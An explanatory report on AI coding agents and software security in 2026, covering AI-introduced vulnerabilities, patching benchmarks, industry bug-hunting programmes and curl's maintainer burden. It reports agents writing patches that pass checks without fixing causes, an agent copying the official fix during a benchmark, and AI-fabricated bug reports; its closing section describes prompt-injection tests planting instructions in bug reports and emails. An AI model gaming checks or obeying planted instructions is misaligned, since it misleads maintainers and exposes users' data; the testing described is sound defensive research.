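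The true total is almost certainly much higher. The group scanned 46,831 published warnings, but only 24% included the fix it needs to trace a flaw. Many AI tools leave no signature, and some developers remove the signatures they find. The AI assistant OpenClaw has had more than 300 published warnings and relies heavily on vibe coding, yet the tracker could link only about 20 of them to AI. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, estimates from such cases that the real number is five to ten times the tracker's count. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao adds that the remaining vulnerabilities are not known to be human-written. Dividing 78 by 46,831 therefore doesn't give AI's share of vulnerabilities.

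The tracker cannot rank tools either. Claude Code appears most often, but Zhao attributes this mainly to its always leaving a signature, while Copilot's autocomplete suggestions leave none. If two tools each caused 100 vulnerabilities, and signatures survived on 90% of one tool's commits and 5% of the other's, the tracker would show 90 vulnerabilities for the first tool and five for the second. A fair ranking would also have to account for how much code each tool wrote. A count of flaws also leaves out the flaws that agents repair, although *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) has begun to look for AI signatures in those repairs.

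Missing signatures affect the other studies too. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several kinds of trace and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching for the agent's own account, as most adoption studies do, found only 3.3% of them. They also found Codex mostly in pull requests and Claude Code mostly in commits, which helps explain why the studies based on AIDev mostly describe Codex, while the Georgia Tech tracker mostly describes Claude Code.

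Software cannot yet fill the gap by recognising an agent's style. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the signatures from millions of commits and trained programs to identify those made by agents. Only a third of the commits flagged by the best program were known to be agents' work. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work, since commits were labelled "human" when no trace of AI was found.

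### Why AI and human code are hard to compare

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this guesswork by using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that records which lines the agent wrote. Its result is nearly the opposite of Kraishan's. Commits written almost entirely by an agent added 0.47 Semgrep warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when person and agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the person wrote everything.

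The two studies differ in ways that could affect their results. Kraishan's data cover pull requests to popular projects, end in July 2025 and are mostly from Codex. Baumann and colleagues studied recorded sessions from 2026 by early users of a new tool. Claude Code was used in 69% of those sessions, and about 16% came from the new tool's maker. Neither study randomly assigned coding tasks to agents and people, so agents may have written more of the code where such flaws are likely, such as web pages that accept text from strangers.

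The size of pull requests can also affect how human and AI code compare. Suppose a person submits ten pull requests of 50 lines each, one of them with a flaw, and an agent submits the same 500 lines as a single pull request with one flaw. The share of flawed pull requests is 10% for the person and 100% for the agent, but the rate per line is the same. Rates per line can mislead too. Baumann and colleagues give an overall rate of 0.13. If that covers all added lines, the vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of them. If the other lines included large imported or generated files with few warnings, the human rate would look lower than it really is.

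The right comparison group depends on the decision. A maintainer deciding whether to accept agents' pull requests needs to compare them with those of the project's usual contributors. A library that cannot afford a programmer may be choosing between a vibe-coded booking site and a paper diary. Strangers cannot read the diary over the internet, so even a site with code as secure as an average programmer's could make the library's bookings less secure.

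Users are exposed only to the flaws that get past review, so the same code can be safe in one project and dangerous in another. If contributors submit ten flaws and reviewers catch 80%, two reach users. If agents double the amount of code, with the same number of flaws per line, and the reviewers, short of time, catch only 60%, eight of the 20 flaws reach users.

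## Controlled tests of automated patching

Coding agents can introduce vulnerabilities, but they can also repair them. If they repaired them reliably, defenders could fix more flaws before attackers used them. Researchers mostly test this ability by giving agents vulnerabilities with known fixes and checking the patches they write. Published success rates for recent agents range from 26% to 97%, and much of that variation arises because studies define success differently.

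### Stages of a repair and standards for success

A repair has five stages: detecting the flaw, reproducing it, locating its cause, writing a patch and checking the patch. Many searches for flaws use fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until one makes it crash. Reproducing the flaw requires a proof of concept, an input that triggers it. Meta (2025), which created the patching benchmark AutoPatchBench, lists similar steps for repairing a crash found by fuzzing. Most benchmarks skip detection and reproduction by giving the agent a crash report and a proof of concept at the start.

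Researchers judge a patch by one or more of these standards:

1. The program no longer crashes on the proof of concept.
2. The known exploit no longer works.
3. The project's existing tests pass.
4. The patch removes the cause of the flaw without changing any other behaviour.

Suppose an agent adds the missing check to the library's loans page, so the known exploit fails and the existing tests pass. The printable version of the page fetches loans through the same function but still has no check, so a stranger can read the records there. The agent would have to put the check in the shared function to remove the cause. Even then, a check that admitted only the borrower would lock out librarians, who need to see everyone's loans.

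*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in mruby, which runs Ruby programs. One part of mruby translates a program into a compact code, and another part executes that code. The translator sometimes passed on a function's inputs in the wrong form, which made the other part read outside its memory and crash. mruby's developers corrected the translator. An agent instead added a check where the crash had occurred. This stopped the reported crash, but similar operations could still read outside their memory, and some inputs now made mruby give wrong answers without crashing.

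### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, seven finalists attacked one another's programs while patching their own. *ATLANTIS* (2025), by the team that won the later contest, describes the first as a proof of concept on simplified programs. The 2016 systems relied on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead to which parts of a program. They worked on machine code for an operating system that DARPA made for the contest, so their success was little evidence of how they would perform on ordinary software.

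The AI Cyber Challenge, which began in 2023, used real open-source projects and gave teams access to language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, held in August 2025 with seven of the original 42 teams. Their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in C and Java projects, most of them written by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of concept up to two. Teams lost points for inaccurate submissions.

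DARPA announced that the teams had together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That cost excludes the two years spent building the systems. Zhang and colleagues report that the systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws and patched 12 of them.

The final scores are a poor measure of patching skill. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to differences in reliability. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have stopped two of the leading systems partway through.

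To measure patching separately, the researchers gave Claude Code a proof of concept for each of the 63 flaws and several attempts to patch each one. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws (84%). Two experts examined the patches and accepted those for only 33 (52%). Some of the rejected patches put an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges. The AI's work cost $120 in total, and the experts' checks took a person-week.

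The contest's top two systems did better, with 79% to 84% of their submitted patches correct. More accurate systems tended to test each patch against several proofs of concept, fuzz the program again after patching or have a model review the patch.

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. These systems are difficult for others to use because the teams designed them for large groups of cloud computers, while most developers need something that runs cheaply on one machine. A project called OSS-CRS has begun to adapt them.

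### 1Password's FLAWED study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password launched a research unit with a much more pessimistic study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects. The study tested GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on six serious vulnerabilities with complex official fixes, in software such as the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. All six had become public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training.

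Each model wrote 540 patches for each vulnerability. The researchers varied the instructions, whether the information in them was correct, and whether the agent could test its work. They removed 400 attempts in which an agent seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080. The two models then graded every patch, and the researchers averaged the grades.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes, which resolved the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1% resolved it but also changed unrelated behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. Clean fixes made up 31% of patches when the agents had only correct guidance and 15% when they had incorrect guidance.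 An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8.

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known vulnerabilities. They also doubt that human review makes such patching worthwhile. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, quotes their argument that someone who understands a vulnerability well enough to review a patch could often have written a correct one. The argument is most convincing for complex flaws like the six they chose. For a simple flaw, reading a one-line patch may take much less time than finding where the line belongs.

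### The case against the 26% figure

Trail of Bits (2026) replied in September with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. It objects that two of the prompts, which account for 22% of the data, told agents to apply the wrong fix. In 36% of the data, agents could not build or run the code. The average also depends heavily on the choice of vulnerabilities, since the clean share ranged from 3% to 60% across the six.

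Trail of Bits then reanalysed the 3,067 patches from trials that allowed testing and did not call for the wrong fix. Of these, 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits says that blocking the exploit does not establish a complete repair. A patch can block it and leave another route open. Because a complete repair must block the exploit, 86% is an upper limit on the share of complete repairs.

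| What counts as success | Patches included | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | All 6,080 | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability resolved and none added, though other behaviour may change | All 6,080 | 46.1% |
| Supplied exploit blocked | 3,067 from the selected trials | 86% |

The gap of 60 percentage points between the first and last rows reflects both a different set of trials and a lower standard. The lower standard accounts for at least 34 of those points. A clean share of 26.0% is about 1,580 patches, and even if all of them came from the 3,067 trials that Trail of Bits selected, only 52% of those trials would have produced a clean patch. If the clean share in the selected trials was 31%, the figure 1Password gives for correct guidance, the standard accounts for about 55 points.

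The 31% figure is uncertain. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), gives a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, citing the original paper, which 1Password updated in October. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the minimum of 34 points doesn't depend on either.

Critics also dispute the grading. The models' verdicts on their own patches matched those of human reviewers in only 65.9% of the cases that people checked, although they agreed 87.7% of the time on whether the original flaw was gone. The two models disagreed with each other on 36.8% of the patches. Agents with a proof of concept were told to stop once they had defeated it, but the graders also looked for other ways to reach the flaw. This makes the grading unfair as a test of whether agents follow instructions, but an incomplete patch still leaves users exposed.

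Some of these errors made the agents look better than they were. The official Linux fix that the graders used as a reference contained a new flaw. 248 of the AI patches repeated it, and the graders caught only 24 of those. If they counted the other 224 as clean, correcting the mistake would lower the overall clean share from 26% to about 22%. The graders also accepted many Chrome patches that had moved the flaw instead of removing it. Other errors made the agents look worse. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on one project, ActiveMQ, penalised a change that a correct fix was supposed to make. Together, these errors make the 26% figure unreliable, but they don't show that the true share is much higher.

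Ottenheimer calls the study disinformation because 1Password published its headline figure despite knowing about the grading failures. The researchers described those failures in their paper, which weakens the charge of deception, though Ottenheimer says the accompanying blog post left them out. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the paper's arithmetic and its claim that there was "very little prior work", since the paper did not cite AutoPatchBench. 1Password replied that it meant to imitate plausible working conditions, including mistaken advice, but accepts that its constraints may have limited the agents.

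Both companies have an interest in the outcome. 1Password used the study, which got wide press coverage, to introduce its research unit. Trail of Bits sells security reviews and works with OpenAI on a programme in which agents find and patch flaws in open-source projects (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). The FLAWED paper had criticised patches from that programme. Hussain, who once worked at Trail of Bits, says the company was also the most recent former employer of everyone who wrote the paper.

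### How often people get a fix wrong

The FLAWED study did not ask people to patch the same vulnerabilities, so it cannot show whether agents are worse than developers at patching. For a partial comparison, Trail of Bits reviewed its consulting clients' first attempts to fix 2,265 vulnerabilities between 2024 and 2026, and 12.5% did not fully fix the problem. These developers knew their own software, had detailed reports and expected a review. The figure may be too low, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake before the formal review. It also can't be compared directly with the FLAWED results, because the vulnerabilities were not chosen for difficulty.

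In one case, a person and an agent did patch the same flaw. An agent working under a Trail of Bits engineer patched a memory error in the web server freenginx, but left one route to the error open and introduced a new crash. The project's maintainer rejected that patch and wrote another, which closed every route but introduced the same crash. The agent and the maintainer had both kept an object in memory long enough to use it safely, but neither had considered what would happen when the program later discarded it.

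### Stricter tests

PatchBench applies the strictest automatic checks so far to a larger set of flaws, with 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues, whose funders include OpenAI, had two reasons to distrust an older benchmark, SEC-bench, on which Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the crash in 97.3% of tasks. First, on average, a quarter of agents' patches there closely resembled the developers' own. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the answers, although two people who correctly fix a simple flaw may also write nearly the same line. Second, Codex usually changed one of the functions that the program was running when it crashed, even where the cause was elsewhere.

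The researchers therefore chose only flaws caused by code outside those functions. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so an agent could not simply reproduce the published patch. The similarity between the agents' patches and the developers' fell to almost nothing.

To check a patch, the researchers first used fuzzing to generate other inputs that triggered the same flaw. The patch failed if any of these caused a memory error in the patched program. They then compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version. The patched program also had to pass the project's own tests. The table shows seven of the 11 agents tested. OpenHands is an open-source agent. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in DARPA's second contest, and they ran on newer models in this test.

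| Agent and model | Original crash stops (%) | Related crashes also stop (%) | Normal behaviour preserved (%) | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
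| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

Of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash, 39% were wrong. The number of crashes stopped is also a poor way to rank agents. OpenHands stopped far more crashes with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

About half of the Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed a later check had the same fault as the mruby patch: they added a local guard that left other ways to reach the flaw. Others deleted the feature that contained the flaw or rejected valid input. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share Codex solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

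The contest systems did worse than general-purpose agents running on the same models. Shen and colleagues blame design restrictions that compensated for weaker models but hinder stronger ones. For example, one component of Atlantis could change only one function per patch.

The 59.2% success rate could overstate or understate how well agents patch flaws. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed all the checks were incomplete, and excluding them would lower its success rate to about 55%. But the tasks are also harder than usual. In SEC-bench, only 92 of 300 flaws had a cause outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent would probably solve a larger share of ordinary memory flaws.

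Before Meta released AutoPatchBench in April 2025, a Google project had fixed 15% of a set of crashes found by fuzzing. AutoPatchBench has 136 tasks and also checks more than whether a patch stops the original crash. It fuzzes the patched program and compares the internal state of its functions with that of the developers' version. Shen and colleagues argue that this general fuzzing rarely finds new ways to trigger the original flaw, and that the comparison can reject good patches because two correct programs may reach the same answer by different steps.

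Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that researchers at Northwestern University gave 112 flaws from 84 projects to three generations of Claude models. They checked the patches with the tests that maintainers had written for each official fix. The newest model, Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time and passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time. A patch for PHP, for example, could stop a crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP is supposed to accept. PHP's existing tests would not catch this, but the test written for the official fix would.

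The researchers also found faults in their own set-up. One agent with web access fetched the official fix within its first four actions, and another copied an earlier related fix from the project's history. A developer might reasonably do the same, but a benchmark that allows it can't measure whether the agent can work out a repair. Other faults lowered scores. One correct patch failed because the agent had added a test that clashed with the maintainers' test file. Telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 points, which supports Trail of Bits' complaint about trials that forbade testing.

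The best results in PatchBench and the Northwestern study are close, at 59% and 61%, but the two used different flaws, models and checks. Neither tested GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, so current agents may do better.

Someone patching a newly discovered flaw can't use the strictest of these checks, because no correct version exists yet for comparison. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on harmless inputs, but this would also flag changes that a correct patch should make. Trail of Bits has published instructions for an agent to write a test that fails before the patch and passes after it, then try at least one other route to the same flaw. In the library's case, the second step could lead the agent to the printable version of the loans page.

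## Automated bug finding and patching in working software

Most patching tests give the agent a known flaw and score its work automatically. In software that people already use, someone has to first find the flaw, then convince the maintainers that it matters, get a patch into a release and wait for users to install it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all tried this on a large scale, and far fewer flaws have reached the later stages than the earlier ones.

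### Counts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was not yet willing to release to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. It does not give the total number they fixed, but Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

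Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% valid. Maintainers had received reports of 5,087 flaws, replied to 3,635 and patched 629. About 63% of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "acknowledged" means only that a maintainer responded, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many flaws maintainers have confirmed.

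The patched share grew from 6% on 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 (Openwall, 2026), to 12% by November. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before publication, some projects patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is weaker now. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch five months later, though some were probably duplicates or false alarms, which need no patch.

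Anthropic now publishes a ledger that gives outsiders a partial check. For each flaw it lists a hash, a short code computed from the full report that would change if anyone edited the report. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check it against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it listed the hash, but not that the flaw is real. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through the ledger about five months into the project and found 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic has since lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of its reports duplicated one another.

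OpenAI's Project Daybreak puts more of its effort into repair. In its Patch the Planet programme, an engineer from Trail of Bits spends a week on each project, checking what the AI finds and helping write the patches. Trail of Bits reports that the first week produced 64 pull requests across 19 projects. Its *From the maintainers* now lists 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. The programme has written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers have accepted 472. Daybreak also includes a scanning tool, Codex Security. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* reports that the tool has scanned more than 30 million commits, though this figure doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed.

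Google uses one system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to patch them. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* describes a batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep found. According to SecurityBrief UK, CodeMender shows its patches to a person only after they pass automatic checks. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. That count is from October 2025, before the models behind the other two programmes existed.

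| Programme | Reported | Confirmed by maintainers | Patched | Released | Installed by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source scans (2 November 2026) | 5,087 | Not disclosed; 3,635 answered | 629 | Not counted separately | Not disclosed |
| Patch the Planet (undated running total) | 2,055 | Not disclosed | 472, with 207 more awaiting a decision | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
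| Big Sleep (one batch) | 20 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| CodeMender (October 2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 72 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Patch the Planet has had 23% of its findings patched, compared with 12% for Glasswing. This may be because Patch the Planet writes patches for maintainers, but the projects it works with also applied to take part, and its "issues" may include bugs that are easier to fix than vulnerabilities.

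Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a model less capable than Mythos Preview. These customers didn't have to contact a volunteer, agree on a publication date or wait for someone else to accept the change. It is unclear how serious the vulnerabilities were, but the speed suggests that much of the delay in open-source projects comes from coordination rather than from writing patches.

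### A flaw in Ghost, from discovery to attack

Early in 2026, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had Claude Opus 4.6 examine a set of open-source projects for Anthropic. One was Ghost, a free program for running blogs and newsletters, which more than 100,000 websites use, according to SecurityWeek (2026). The blog HackingPassion (2026) reports that Claude took 90 minutes to find an SQL injection flaw in Ghost that let a stranger read a site's database and take control of the site.

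Anthropic reported the vulnerability to Ghost's developers on 16 February, and they released a patch on the 19th (Anthropic's records give the 18th). Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks* (2026) dates the first known attack to 7 May, 11 weeks after the patch. Attackers took over more than 700 sites that had not installed the patch and used the sites' articles to spread malware to readers. None of these accounts gives a date by which most sites had updated. The developers released the patch in about three days, so nearly all of the avoidable delay was in installing it.

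Anthropic's later scans found a flaw that the February patch had already fixed. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* (2026) shows that the company logged it on 29 March and sent it to Ghost on 8 May, the day after the first known attack. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer a report waits for review, the more likely it is that the flaw has already been patched, but a maintainer still has to read the report.

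### What happened to curl

The best record of reading such reports comes from curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, frequently publishes accounts of the reports the project receives.

In 2025, many of those reports were made up by AI and described functions and crashes that didn't exist. curl was then paying a bounty for real vulnerabilities. According to LWN (2026), Stenberg first asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts, but public shaming helped a little. curl ended the bounty at the start of February 2026, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now says that the project never pays for reports.

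The quality of reports then improved quickly. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by April curl was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. The end of the bounty had removed one reason to send junk, but it can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trends. Better models probably explain much of the remaining improvement. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI.

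Better reports took more work to handle. A maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function in minutes, but must investigate a plausible fault. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick. By late May, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) counted 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg (2026) wrote in the weekly letter *Daniel's week* that about ten new reports arrived each day for several days in October. At four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full time.

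Many reports describe a real fault but wrongly call it a vulnerability. At the end of October, curl applied to join Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects at their request, and on 5 November it got 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
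| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The maintainers considered all five confirmed vulnerabilities low severity. They had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% would have been somewhat higher a year earlier.

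These verdicts help explain how Anthropic can report that 94% of reviewed flaws are valid while maintainers complain about wasted effort. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem. Anthropic's figure also includes flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because normal use of the program never reaches the faulty code. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find bugs no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways nobody would.

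### The complaint and the replies

Stenberg describes the main maintainers as overloaded and near their limit. They can't ignore the reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities and another body can issue a CVE if curl refuses to. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that from 26 October the project would handle all reports of low or medium severity in public, so that more people could help assess them and check the fixes. Stenberg accepts that attackers, who can also read the reports, will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, after a steep rise in AI-written changes that some contributors didn't seem to understand.

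Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can burden maintainers, several of whom asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to write patches. It says it pays outside firms to reproduce many of the flaws before it reports them, takes maintainers' workload into account, and funds help through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. It has since promised to move its support "from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing, fixing, and deploying patched software". OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) similarly argues that having engineers review findings first will reduce the burden on maintainers.

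Some maintainers agree. Trail of Bits quotes one who said that the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days and that its reports were better than any others the project had received that year. Trail of Bits chose the quotations, so they show that the approach can work, but not how often. The maintainers quoted praise the engineers at least as much as the AI, and a week of an expert's time for every project is much harder to supply than another scan. Stenberg is less satisfied with OSS-Scanner. Some of its suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay so trivial.

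### How long attackers and users take

Estimates of how soon attacks begin differ widely. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from CVE publication to listing was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23%, there was evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025.

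Google Cloud (2026), by contrast, gives a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch was available. This figure comes from break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull a mean far below the median. The two figures cover different flaws, so they don't show that attackers slowed down in 2026. Installing updates quickly could have prevented the attacks on Ghost, but it can't stop an attack that comes before the patch.

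Many organisations leave patches uninstalled long after attacks have started. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. According to Information Security Buzz (2026), Verizon's annual report found that organisations had fully fixed 26% of the listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. Tenable (2026), which contributed data to the report, reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43.

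Qualys, another contributor, tracked each listed flaw on each machine as a separate case. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Organisations fixed more cases than ever, but the total grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Qualys sells software for managing this work, so it benefits from the conclusion that manual patching can't keep up. All of these delays are from 2025, so many users were already falling behind before Glasswing and Daybreak began adding patches.

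### Why faster finding can raise risk for a time

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, new tools find 100 a month, and its maintainers can fix 20 a month. After ten months the tools have found every flaw, but 800 are still unpatched, and the maintainers need another 40 months to fix them. If attackers run the same tools, the number of flaws they can use climbs to 800 before it starts to fall. The program eventually becomes much safer, but if its developers add 20 new flaws a month, the backlog never shrinks.

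This adds delays to the earlier model of attackers and defenders. Installing patches makes the delays longer, and attackers can learn from a published patch by comparing the old and new versions. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, people with AI tools immediately search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Most of them report what they find, but an attacker could do the same search and keep the results secret. Anthropic also expects a dangerous interim period and urges developers to release patches sooner and users to test and install them faster.

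There was little sign of a surge in attacks by the middle of 2026. Garrity found that the number of newly published CVEs rose by 45% over the previous half-year, while the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, much as in earlier years. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, 14 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. The flaw in Ghost was the only exploited one from Anthropic's published findings. Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped so far, and that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

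That conclusion may be too early. Evidence of an attack often appears months after a CVE, and the data end in June, when the strongest models were still restricted. The count also leaves out undetected attacks. A safer conclusion is that the extra flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in known attacks.

### The Open Source Security Foundation's advice

The Foundation published a guide in 2026 for developers and researchers who use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. Wheeler, its lead author, advises them not to assume that AI can fix every vulnerability correctly. The guide compares AI systems to junior developers. The systems can be especially good at fixes confined to one or a few neighbouring lines, once someone has told them what needs fixing. They are weakest on complex flaws, where the fix depends on knowledge of the project.

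The guide warns that a patch may fix only one special case of a flaw, add a new vulnerability, or break something that used to work, so it gives separate advice on verifying fixes. Wheeler treats the disputed 26% success rate from 1Password's study as evidence only about complex flaws. The guide's judgment applies only to the models of 2026. It doesn't predict how much better later models will be, but notes that not everyone can use the best systems.

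For a project like curl, this advice is easier to follow for the patch than for the report. A maintainer can test a suggested fix, but deciding whether a strange combination of options is a vulnerability requires knowing how people use the software. Stenberg finds that both AI and human reporters are still bad at making this judgment.

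## Tests of agents that read hostile text while using tools

An overloaded maintainer might let an agent sort incoming bug reports. The agent would then read text from strangers while holding permissions that the strangers lack, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Researchers measure this danger by planting instructions in material that agents read and counting how often the agents follow them. The most resistant agents now ignore nearly all known attacks, but attackers who can practise and retry still often succeed.

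### How a test works

Researchers give an agent an ordinary task and plant an instruction in something it has to read to complete it. For the library, the task might be to fix the booking form, and the bug report might also ask for the database password. A program then checks whether the password appears in the agent's public reply and whether the form works. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. Researchers also check whether the form works because an agent that refused every task would never obey an attacker but would be useless.

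An early benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's agents work with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. The planted text sits inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, and ordinary code checks the outcome, such as whether money has moved. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task openly, as if the user had asked for it, because an agent too weak to make a bank transfer would otherwise look secure.

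However, agents shouldn't ignore every instruction they find. For example, an agent may need to run the test command given in a project's documentation. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, therefore includes helpful third-party instructions, according to *StepGuard* (2026). A defence that blocks all third-party instructions would stop the attacks but also prevent the agent from completing some tasks.

### Two public competitions

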